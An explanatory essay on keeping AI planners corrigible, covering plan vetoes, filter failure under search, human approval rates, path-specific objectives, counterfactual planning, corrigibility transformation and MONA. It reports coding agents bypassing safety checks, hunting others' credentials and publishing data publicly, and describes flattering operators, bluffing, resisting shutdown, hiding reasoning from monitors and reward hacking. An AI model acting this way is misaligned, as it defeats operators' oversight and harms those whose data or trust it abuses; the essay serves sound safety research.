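Coding agents already behave a little like this when something blocks them, without any sign of hostile intent. In one incident Anthropic recorded, a deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. In another, the agent could not log in and began searching files for credentials belonging to other people or tasks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish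 it on a public code-sharing site.

### Whitelists and what they cost

A whitelist blocks all four messages in the table with one rule. Suppose it permits the AI to influence the operators' decision only through a report in a fixed format, with the design, the cost and the test results, delivered a week beforehand. The planner can't use the hint about a rival or the quoted promises because they aren't on the list, even if nobody had thought of them. If the operators forget an entry on a whitelist, they lose a good plan but can add the entry later, whereas a forgotten entry on a blacklist may let a bad plan through.

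The planner still looks for the best route the list permits, which might mean, for example, choosing the test conditions that make the design look best. Whitelists also fail when their entries are too broad, and people who dislike interruptions write broad ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing, at another 43%.

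The main drawback of a whitelist is that the planner never considers plans outside it. If the operators permit only processes that existing chemical plants already use, the planner will not consider the nanofactory, or a safer version whose machines can build only the capture material. Nor will it offer the operators a small sample to test for themselves, which would probably inform them better than a report. These losses are also hard to notice because the operators never see the excluded plans. If they instead struck a pathway from a proposed plan, they could see what they were giving up.

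Hossain and colleagues measured a drawback of this kind. Their monitor can return "unknown" when its records are incomplete, and in their tests the system blocked unknown actions as well as forbidden ones. With complete records, blocking these actions reduced the number of attacked runs in which one agent did something unauthorised from 52 of 120 to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. With partial records, it completed 92.

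Combining a whitelist with a blacklist may be the most practical choice. Operators could whitelist the few ways the AI is allowed to affect people or its own powers, and use a blacklist for ordinary engineering, where a wider search is more useful and tests can reveal many mistakes.

### How search defeats an imperfect filter

Either kind of list works as a filter on the planner's candidates, and the harm from a filter's mistakes depends on how the planner chooses among the plans that pass. Suppose 10% of candidate plans hide a bad pathway. The reviewers are strict: they reject 99% of the bad plans, and 50% of the good ones as well. The share of bad plans among those they accept is

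(0.1 × 0.01) ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.001 ÷ 0.451 ≈ 0.2%.

The planner picks the accepted plan with the highest score, and a high score often comes from a bad pathway, as it does from praise in the flattering plan. The planner can therefore pick a bad plan more often than a random choice would, which is about once in 450 tries. If every bad plan outscores every good one, the planner picks a bad plan whenever at least one has passed. With n accepted plans, the probability of that is 1 − (1 − 0.0022)ⁿ.

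| Accepted plans to choose from | Chance that the best one is bad |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 89% |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, but a planner that searches more is more likely to find one of their rare mistakes. If scores were unrelated to hidden pathways, the chance would stay at 0.2% however long the planner searched, so the argument depends on how far bad pathways raise scores. Assuming that they always win is extreme, but a weaker link would also make the chosen plan worse than the average accepted one.

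The reviewers would have to read about 2,200 candidates to get 1,000 accepted plans, which would take about 370 hours at ten minutes per candidate. People could not do this for every task, so they would more likely judge a few plans and train a model to predict their vetoes on the rest. The planner would then be searching for that model's mistakes too.

### Stopping at an adequate plan

One reply is mild optimisation, from Yudkowsky's list, in which the planner stops searching once it has an adequate plan. Suppose 10% of the accepted plans are adequate, including all the bad ones. A planner that takes the first adequate plan picks a bad one about 2.2% of the time, compared with 89% for a planner that takes the best of 1,000. If the operators raise the standard until only 1% of accepted plans are adequate, the 2.2% rises to 22%.

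The result therefore depends on the threshold they set. In the carbon-capture example, a threshold of 0.5 allows all three original plans, but 0.7 allows only the flattering one. Langosco's list in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* suggests a plan with, say, more than a 99% chance of completing the task. That target is safe only if some harmless plan can meet it.

Another contributor to that thread preferred the plan at the 90th percentile of all solutions to one with 90% of the highest possible score, because even 90% of an extreme score may require an extreme plan. The contributor pointed out that this rule leaves open which plans to rank and when two plans count as different, and that it fails if half the plans the AI comes up with are disastrous.

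### Keeping the safety check out of the search

The other reply is Yudkowsky's principle of separate questioners. A separate component answers a yes-or-no safety question, such as whether a plan has effects beyond the coming year, and flags the plan if so. The planner does not use the answer to shape its plans. The questioner can safely look further ahead than the planner because it does not pursue any outcome.

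If the planner did use the answers, passing the check would become one of its aims. It could pass by leaving out the bad pathway or by hiding it in a form the check misses, and the search would favour whichever was easier. Human designers can cause the same problem. A contributor to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* warned that people who keep adjusting a system after each visible failure may end up selecting for failures they cannot see.

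The principle conflicts with the loop, in which the planner has to learn what the operators rejected so that it can plan again. One compromise is to use two checks. In the first, the operators reject pathways and the planner learns which ones. In the second, a separate questioner does a final check and reports the result only to the operators. If a plan fails the final check, the operators stop and investigate instead of asking for another version.

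Anthropic follows part of this principle. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action. In tests, the classifier did worse when it also received the explanations and the results of commands. However, the system gives the agent a reason for each refusal and tells it to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and calls in a person.

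A limit like this matters because every new attempt is another chance for the reviewer to make a mistake. If a reviewer misses 1% of bad plans and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one bad plan gets through is 3% after three bad plans, 18% after twenty, and 63% after a hundred. A planner that learned from each refusal would get a bad plan through more often than this.

### How carefully people review

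The calculation assumed reviewers who catch 99% of bad plans. People approving the actions of real AI agents catch far fewer. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission, up from the 93% it reported in March. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

A controlled study by Anthropic is more worrying. The company hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the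 results to justify replacing human approval with its classifier, but the gap between 13.6% and 99% is still very large.

If reviewers caught 13.6% of bad plans and accepted 97% of good ones, about 9% of the accepted plans in the earlier example would be bad. The highest-scoring of only ten accepted plans would then be bad about 61% of the time, assuming again that bad plans score higher than good ones.

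Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the other nine paid crowd workers to judge questions they had no stake in. Operators who know chemical engineering and have a stake in the plant may therefore do much better than Anthropic's testers.

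Experience does not remove the problem, however. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python oversaw a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. They left 43 of the 71 hidden defects unresolved, and in 79% of those cases they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. An obvious failure made them more careful, but only briefly. They found 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that operators who plant sabotaged plans to keep reviewers alert would have to do so often.

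People seem to treat plans differently from single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but 3% of its requests for permission, which is encouraging for an approval loop that asks about plans. These figures don't show whether users reject the right plans, since they may turn down a safe plan because it is slow or ugly.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested how 248 people worked with an AI assistant on everyday tasks. Among participants who could not edit the assistant's plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. Letting people edit the plans did not improve their judgement of which to trust. Editing partly repaired the worst plan but slightly lowered the average quality, mostly because people damaged plans that had been correct.

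*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the safest policy asks for approval less often than it could, because a reviewer who receives only five requests reads each carefully, but one who has reached the three-hundredth routine request is likely to click through a malicious one. This favours limiting the loop to a short list of the pathways that matter most and few rounds of planning. Even a careful reviewer can still fall for a message designed to exploit them, and reducing their workload does not solve that.

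### Plans that nobody can explain

A veto requires operators to understand the plans they are judging, but the most useful plans may be too complicated to understand. One contributor to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* feared that people might not understand any of the plans worth asking an AI for. In that case, a rule against plans that people misunderstand would make the AI safe but useless.

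The engineer in the same thread would reject such plans. Engineers cannot tell a review board that it wouldn't understand why their design is safe, and the engineer saw no reason to hold a very intelligent AI to a lower standard. Reviewers in safety engineering ask how each part could fail and how bad the result would be, and they turn the design down if they are still uncertain afterwards.

This is a good default because it makes the AI responsible for explaining its plans. Operators lose the difference in value between the best plan and the best plan that people can follow. In the carbon-capture example, that might mean accepting the conventional plant's score of 0.54 instead of the nanofactory's 0.665. Operators can accept this loss when the conventional plan does the job, but the rule is much harder to keep if every understandable plan fails, or if a competitor is willing to use plans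 that people can't follow.

The disagreement also depends on how much the operators have to understand. They don't need to be able to invent a plan to check it, just as a reader can follow a proof that only a gifted mathematician could have found. Another contributor to the thread proposed asking the AI for a small, readable program that produces the answer, and testing the program on cases where people already know the result. This works for a simulation of the capture material, which operators can compare with laboratory measurements, but less well for a factory that nobody has built before, because the first full test would be carrying out the plan.

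## Planning as if only the approved pathways existed

Once the operators have vetoed a pathway, the planner needs a precise instruction for its next search. An instruction to avoid influencing people would rule out almost every useful plan, so Farquhar and colleagues instead change how the planner scores its plans. The planner calculates how well each plan would do if the vetoed pathway carried no influence, and picks the plan with the highest score. It then carries out that plan in the real world, where the pathway still exists.

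### Delicate states

The method divides the world into a robust part, S, which the agent may use in pursuit of its goal, and a delicate part, Z, which it may not. A person's political beliefs might be delicate. In the carbon-capture example, Z is everything about the operators that affects whether they carry a plan through, such as their mood, attention and health.

A state is delicate if it is subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if it is hard to write a reward for, and Farquhar and colleagues give five possible reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank the alternatives, as with political views. There may be a ranking, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it. The agent may be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces the reward. The law may forbid the reward, as it might for an agent that deliberately moves a market price. Or the designers may want to leave the matter to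 someone else, much as a society asks judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

A state is "manipulable" if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. This is a reason to remove the agent's motive for influencing the state, but doing so makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to damage it. The researchers compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box that comes apart when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, though a single example of accidental damage shows that it isn't.

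### Scoring only the permitted effects

The mathematics comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation. In 2001 he defined the path-specific effect, which measures how much one variable affects another along only the chosen routes. Medical researchers use it to study treatments, and Carey notes that work on fairness applies it to the routes by which a person's sex or race affects a decision.

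Take a causal model M with graph G, and let G′ be the same graph with only the permitted arrows. The aim is to find how an outcome Y changes when X moves from a reference value x̄ to a new value x. One first runs the model with x̄ and records the value of every variable. One then runs it with x, but only the permitted arrows carry new values, and each of the other arrows carries the value recorded in the first run. The path-specific effect is the difference in Y between the two runs:

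SE_G′(x, x̄; Y, ε) = Y(x along G′, x̄ along the other arrows) − Y(x̄)

The symbol ε stands for all the chance factors in the model, which are the same in both runs.

Farquhar and colleagues turn this measurement into a goal. Their path-specific objective for an action a is

SE_G′(a, ā; 𝒰, ε), computed in the model M with future policy π

Here ā is a default action, 𝒰 is the sum of all the agent's rewards, and π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. With π fixed, the agent has only one decision to evaluate at a time.

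To protect the delicate state, the designers leave out of G′ every arrow that runs into Z from the agent's actions or from the robust state. The arrows that run out of Z remain, so the agent still takes the operators' state into account. The main result is that the objective then equals, apart from a constant,

𝒰(π, a, Z_ā)

This is the total reward if the agent takes action a and the delicate state develops as it would have under the default action. The constant is the reward for the default action, which is the same for every plan and so doesn't affect which plan scores highest. No path now runs from the decision through Z to the reward, so by the graphical test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

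In a new, simpler example with invented figures, the reward is the quality of the design multiplied by the chance that the operators carry out the plan. The default action is to send a plain report on a design they already have. That design has a quality of 0.4, and the report leaves the chance at 0.5.

| Plan | Design quality | Real chance | Ordinary score | Score with the chance held at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
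| Default | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Conventional | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

An ordinary planner picks the flattering plan, which scores 0.45 against the conventional plan's 0.30. With the operators' state held at its default, the flattering plan scores only 0.25, so the planner picks the conventional plan, which still scores 0.30. The flattering plan beats the default by 0.25, but only 0.05 comes from its design. The other 0.20 comes from its effect on the operators, which the objective doesn't count.

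This design also deals with the earlier tricks for getting round a ban on praise. They all work through the operators' state, so each scores 0.25 and the planner gains nothing by switching between them.

The result describes an agent that maximises the objective, but training may produce one that doesn't. In a related setting, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

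### Influence without a motive

Another plan uses a nanofactory and has a quality of 0.65. Its machinery leaks and makes the operators ill, so the chance that they carry the plan through falls to 0.1. Its real score is 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.065, the lowest of all the plans. But with the chance held at 0.5, it scores 0.325 and beats the conventional plan's 0.30.

The method has made this choice worse. An ordinary planner would have needed healthy operators to finish the job, so it would have rejected the leaking nanofactory. The new objective removes the motive to keep the operators healthy along with the motive to manipulate them. In the researchers' terms, the operators' health is not stable, so a path-specific objective alone can't protect it.

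A simple precaution is to calculate both scores and show them to the operators. The scores are the same for the conventional plan, but the real score is 0.20 higher for the flattering plan and 0.26 lower for the nanofactory. In both cases, the gap reveals an effect on the operators. As with the nanofactory's toxic waste earlier, the gap would not reveal harm that doesn't affect the reward, such as an illness that appears only after the work is finished.

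The objective also allows an agent to take advantage of changes it did not plan. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1, and the short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and collects 10. An agent that holds the person's position fixed takes the long way, because in its calculation the short way stays blocked whatever it does.

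If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. They think this flexibility is often desirable, and it probably is for an unrelated accident. But suppose a report happens to flatter the operators and raises the chance of approval to 0.9. If the method holds their current state fixed, the planner will start its next calculation from 0.9 and benefit from flattery it had no motive to produce.

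### The recommendation experiment

The researchers also tested the method on a simulated article-recommendation website that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network chooses which article to show a user and earns one point if the user clicks. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. All users become slightly more interested in whatever topic they see, but their interests change at a tenth of the rate of their loyalty.

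The simulation used 20 environments and ran for 2,000 steps. The networks learned from clicks throughout, and every ten steps, copies of the best networks replaced the worst. This replacement can favour manipulation, because a network whose users have become more predictable gets more clicks.

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust. They assumed that a website may earn loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change what people like. They changed the score that determined which networks to copy, using three different estimates of the users' interests:

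- the interests that users had at the start
- the interests they would have developed if the recommendations had been random
- the interests they would have developed if each user's favourite topic had become slightly more popular with them at every step

Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary training. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. None noticeably reduced accuracy or changed how loyalty developed, and they added less than 15% to training time.

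The interests still drifted. Even a random recommender changed them, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender changes them faster, since it keeps showing each user the same topics. The experiment also included context swapping, an earlier method that moves the networks to different environments at every step. It reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but it eventually made the networks more accurate, which led to more drift.

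This is fairly good evidence that the method reduces the motive it targets. It is much weaker evidence about real users, because the researchers wrote the rules for how interests change and could calculate the alternatives exactly.

### Choosing the default

The default action determines which version of the operators the planner plans for. Farquhar and colleagues prefer a policy baseline, where designers choose a policy they trust and simulate how the delicate state would develop under it. If they can't simulate this, they can use a rule for how the state usually changes, or hold it at its present value. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the action the agent is considering, or the motive returns. If they instead use the state that the agent's own actions would produce, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

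In the example above, changing the default chance from 0.5 to another number would not change the ranking, because every score would change by the same factor. But real plans depend on people in different ways. Suppose the planner has designed a pilot plant and a full-sized plant, both with a quality of 0.6. Operators with a week to read the report carry through the pilot with probability 0.5 and the full plant with probability 0.3. If they have an hour, the probabilities are 0.3 for the pilot and 0.6 for the full plant.

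| Default | Score of the pilot plant | Score of the full plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The report arrives a week early | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| The report arrives an hour early | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Neither planner has an incentive to hurry the operators, but the second chooses the plan that works best if they are hurried. The operators should therefore approve the default as well as the pathways.

Several earlier safety methods are versions of the same calculation with different defaults. Most were designed to stop agents from tampering with their own rewards.

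| Earlier method | What it protects | What it uses in the calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that issues rewards | The result of a different action drawn from the agent's own policy |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward function | The reward function that would have resulted from a default policy |
| Current-reward optimisation | The reward function | The present reward function |
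| Frozen preference model | Users' preferences | A model of preferences that the agent learned once and no longer updates |
| Context swapping | The distribution of users | Other environments that develop separately |

Farquhar and colleagues point out that all of these methods also need the protected state to be stable, a requirement missing from the original proposals.

A forerunner is an idea of Chris Olah's that Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, helped to formalise. The agent chooses an action A to get a good outcome C, while ignoring its effect through a channel B. If d describes the agent's actual behaviour and d′ an alternative, the alternative's score is

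v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

The symbol ~ means "drawn from", and do(A) means setting A directly. When an alternative is scored, B still responds to the agent's actual behaviour, while everything else responds to the alternative. The agent's behaviour is optimal if no alternative scores higher under this rule. The default is therefore the agent's own behaviour, so a solution must be optimal when it is also the default.

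A commenter illustrated this with a game in which the AI outputs 0 or 1, an antagonist sees the output, and the AI wins if the antagonist outputs a different number. The antagonist copies the AI, so the AI always loses. Under Taylor's rule, however, tossing a coin is optimal, with a predicted success rate of 50%. The AI ignores its output's effect on the antagonist, and would continue to do so however many times it lost.

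Another comment described an AI that ignores warning signs. A coin toss decides whether people will press a button, and the AI sees the coin before it acts. It gets a reward of 2 for making a paperclip if they press the button, and 1 for making a staple if they don't. Choosing based on the coin would give an average reward of 1.5. But the calculation treats the button press as independent of the coin the AI has seen, so the expected reward always appears to be 1 for a paperclip and 0.5 for a staple. The AI therefore always makes paperclips, and its average reward is 1. A path-specific objective can avoid this mistake if its estimate of the delicate state accounts for what the agent has already observed.

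### Effects that no experiment can measure

Even with a correct graph and a sensible default, experiments may not reveal the score the planner needs. Suppose a plant's first month can go smoothly or badly. A smooth start means the plant will work later, which is a permitted route to the goal, but it also reassures the operators, which is a blocked one. The objective combines the plant the new plan would produce with the operators as they would have been after the default plan's first month, and nobody can run both plans at the same site in the same month.

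Running the plans at many sites does not solve this. Suppose each plan starts smoothly at half of all sites, for reasons nobody can observe. The reward is 1 if the plant works and the operators are reassured, and 0 otherwise. The score is 0.5 if both plans start smoothly at the same sites, 0.25 if their smooth starts are independent, and 0 if they start smoothly at opposite sites, because a working plant then never coincides with reassured operators. Trials that run one plan at each site give the same results in all three cases.

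Farquhar and colleagues cite a general theorem about this problem, which arises when a variable such as the first month affects the outcome through both a permitted and a blocked route. In their setting, only effects over a single time step avoid it. Designers can calculate the score in a simulator by running both plans with the same chance events. Sometimes they can make further assumptions or put bounds on the score. An inaccurate estimate can still remove the motive to influence people if the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action, but it may lead the planner to choose a bad plan.

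Later research has not removed this limit. *Look Back* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, starts from the same problem. Causal models that predict the same result for every action can still differ on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The paper's method avoids this problem because it uses imagined outcomes only to estimate how to improve an ordinary objective, and any model that fits the data gives the right estimate on average. In a path-specific objective, the imagined outcome is part of the goal, so the choice of model can change which plan scores highest.

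### When one variable stands in for another

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a more practical way for the method to fail. In its example, a video game chooses opponents for new players. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon was decisive and buy one. To remove the incentive to arrange such losses, the designers calculate predicted sales as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

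This works if the opponent carries either a plain sword or a flashy, expensive one. The player learns the same skills from both fights, so with opinions held fixed, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword. If the expensive weapon is a mace instead, a player who loses to it comes to think more highly of maces and also starts to learn how to use one. The system then has to predict what a player would buy after learning about maces but keeping the old opinion of them, and it has no data on such players.

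Two explanations fit the system's records equally well. Players may buy maces because they think highly of them, or because they have learned to use them. Holding opinions fixed works as intended if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, it changes nothing and the system keeps sending opponents with maces. A few unusual players might fit the missing description, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks without noticing how powerful it seemed. The system would then base its treatment of all players on these few.

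The same could happen to the flattering plan. Praised operators check the figures less carefully. If praise and careless checking always occur together in the planner's records, it may learn that carelessness leads to approval and ignore mood. Holding only the mood fixed would then leave the flattering plan's score at 0.45. In a correct causal model, the carelessness would result from the praise, but the planner may not have learned such a model.

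The researchers who had defined the incentive conceded in a reply that an agent can still influence a variable as a side effect. They had renamed the "control incentive" an "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. The critics answered that the problem was worse than side effects, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

Farquhar and colleagues also admit that it is hard to decide how to divide the real world into variables, and hard to observe beliefs. Someone must make the moral decision about what counts as delicate. In the loop, the operators make that decision through their vetoes, but the vetoes don't provide the graph or the measurements.

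### Blocking useful influence

A path-specific objective can also remove an agent's reason to help people. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests such an objective in two small games. In the first, an agent is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The agent earns 2 if the opponent does not attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

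The opponent attacks only agents that retreat. An agent that always defends earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. An honest agent, which retreats when it is weak, earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. An ordinary learner therefore bluffs by defending even when it is weak. When the researchers removed the arrow from the agent's choice to the opponent's, the agent's choice affected only its reward for acting according to its type, and the agent learned to be honest.

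In the second game, the agent knows a number and the other player has to guess it. The agent usually earns a reward when the guess is correct, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the other player. All of its rewards depend on influencing the guess. With that path removed, every message scores the same, so the agent learns neither to lie nor to tell the truth.

The alternative in this study was shielding, in which a program checks each new policy for deception and keeps the last safe one if it finds any. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. But it needed a safe policy to start from, and the program checked every possible situation, which would probably be impossible outside such small games.

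In the loop's case, this is another reason to protect only a narrow variable, such as how flattered the operators feel, rather than everything they believe.

### Counterfactual planning

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, takes a similar approach but describes it as editing the world in which the agent plans. His designs use diagrams of two worlds. The learning world is the real environment, where the agent acts and collects observations. The planning world is a model built from those observations, which the designers deliberately change. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and takes that action in the real one.

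His main example is an agent with an input terminal through which people can correct its reward function. Suppose the current function gives one point for each paperclip, and the agent can make ten in the next step. It could instead use that step to enter a new function that gives 10^10000 points. An ordinary planner takes over the terminal. The reward is so large that the planner would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning.

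Holtman changes the planning world so that the current reward function scores every future step. Entering a new function then earns no reward in the first step and no extra reward later, so the agent makes paperclips instead. People can still correct the agent because it rereads the terminal before making each new plan.

The general recipe resembles the fourth step of the loop. Designers choose the variables that the agent should have no reason to control. They find every path from a decision to the reward that passes through one of these variables, then delete or redirect arrows until no such path remains. Deleting the reward would also remove these paths, but it would leave the agent without a goal. The difficulty is removing the unwanted paths while keeping the plan useful.

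In comments on Armstrong and Gorman's critique, Holtman gives an example of how such an edit affects plans with several steps. A website suggests five posts in a row, and a user who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves. Users click on each post about cats with probability 0.5. They click on a first post about pandas with probability only 0.4, but reading it makes them like pandas so much that they click on all the others. The panda series gets 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, against about 0.97 for the cat series. If the planner holds users' opinions fixed, it expects only 0.66 clicks from the panda series and chooses the cats. It no longer has a reason to try to change people's tastes, although the cat posts may still change them.

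Removing one causal path from an agent's planning does not remove incentives that come through other paths. Holtman's agent has no reason to control the terminal's signal, but it might still dismantle the terminal to make paperclips from the metal. He suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of scrap metal closer.

Holtman also designs a stop button that has no effect in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to protect itself from it. But if the agent considers threatening people to make them produce paperclips, it may predict that the threat will work better once they can't reach the button. He calls this an indirect incentive. In the loop, the operators should therefore veto coercion as well as interference with the button.

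The people in the planning world can also behave differently from real people because they have no working terminal. In some of Holtman's earlier simulations, they attacked the agent. An agent that predicts an attack may prepare for one in the real world, where people have no reason to attack. Holtman warns that making the people in the planning world stronger to discourage the agent from fighting them could make this agent more dangerous.

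Another of his designs deals with Langosco's worry about predictions that come true because the AI influenced the world to match them. The AI answers questions about the future, but in its planning world people always see a blank screen instead of the answer. It therefore picks the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it, and has no reason to choose words that make the answer come true. The AI must predict how people react to a blank screen, which is difficult because in reality they never see one. Designers could occasionally show a real blank screen, or let the AI learn from cases where people read an answer to an unrelated question.

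*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) pursues the same aim through training. Its predictor can forecast the consequences of actions, but its developers may not use the real consequences of its own answers to decide which version to train or keep. Even choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release would break this rule, because a version could have become accurate by steering events. The rule removes that pressure towards manipulation, but the paper treats the risk of training producing a dangerous predictor by accident as a separate question.

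### Planning as if nobody could change the goal

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to correction and shutdown. There are more ways for an AI to prevent its operators from changing its goal than anyone can list. Hudson therefore lets the AI refuse any update without effort or penalty, so it no longer has a reason to spend effort on blocking updates by other means. Hudson then removes the reason to refuse by scoring every action as if the AI had refused the update and adding a small bonus if it actually accepts.

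In the formula for the new reward, Q is the total reward that the AI predicts under its original goal, s is the current situation, and a₀ is the same basic action combined with a refusal. The bonus is δ:

new reward = Q(s, a₀) + δ if the AI accepts updates

In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. A button elsewhere prevents such requests, but reaching it takes a detour. Suppose, with invented figures, that reaching the target gives a reward of 10, the detour subtracts 1, accepting shutdown requests on the direct route lowers the expected reward to 5, and the bonus is 0.1.

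| Action | Original score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes directly to the target and accepts any request to shut down, as its operators wanted. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformation makes a goal corrigible without changing which basic actions are best. It works for goals that do not include the AI keeping that goal.

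The method does not discourage an agent from blocking updates when doing so has no downside for the agent, so the operators have to ensure that disrupting their update channel has at least a slight downside. In experiments on simple grids, agents resisted correction after standard training but not when given the transformed goals. Hudson also tried a version of the method on language models by changing only their instructions, which greatly reduced how often the models disguised their written reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

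Hudson's agent is short-sighted in that it receives its whole reward when it chooses an action, before any consequences occur. The reward comes from the agent's own prediction of those consequences. *MONA* (2025) also trains agents to look only one step ahead, but uses people's judgement of the step instead of the agent's prediction.

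## Training a model on approval of its steps instead of on outcomes

Path-specific objectives and Holtman's edited planning worlds both require a planner whose world model has variables and arrows that designers can find and change. A language model is instead a network of billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts to make text that earned a high reward more likely. It has no labelled node for the operators' mood, so designers can't hold that variable at a default value.

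Designers control the training process, which has its own causal structure. The model produces text, the text changes the world, and rewards arrive, some immediately and some much later. Designers decide which rewards count towards which piece of text. If a reward from the second month of a project never affects how training adjusts the first month's behaviour, training doesn't push the model to spend the first month preparing for that reward.

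### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to a 2014 essay by Christiano, which is still online as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He imagines an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh would consider good, even if better ones exist.

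An action therefore has to look good to both of them, which limits Arthur to the lesser of their two abilities. Christiano thought this limit was less severe than it sounds. Most of Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so Arthur can imagine a Hugh who has hours, assistants and powerful computers for every decision. Hugh can also rate very small decisions, such as which line of play to explore next, and billions of well-judged small decisions could produce much better chess than Hugh could play himself.

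Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will probably behave carelessly too, but he will not relentlessly pursue a wrong goal. How Hugh rates actions still matters. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Suppose Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for a detour (these figures are invented). Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

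Christiano thought the most important question was whether anyone could build a capable agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside it. Arthur might start pursuing good predictions as a goal in order to predict Hugh's ratings well.

### How MONA differs from ordinary reinforcement learning

In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that resembles Christiano's idea. Sebastian Farquhar, the first author of the paper on path-specific objectives, led the team.

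MONA is meant to prevent a type of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* distinguishes single-step hacks, where one bad action scores well, from multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps that would not be enough on their own. Multi-step hacks are often harder to notice because each step can look harmless, and an early step can make the evaluation of a later one unreliable.

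In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each step according to the rewards that follow it, right up to the end of the task. For the first of T steps, and leaving out the discount that usually shrinks later rewards, it aims to maximise

r₁ + E[r₂ + r₃ + … + r_T]

where r₁ is the immediate reward and E is the expected value. MONA replaces the later rewards with a single number, A₁, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task:

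r₁ + A₁

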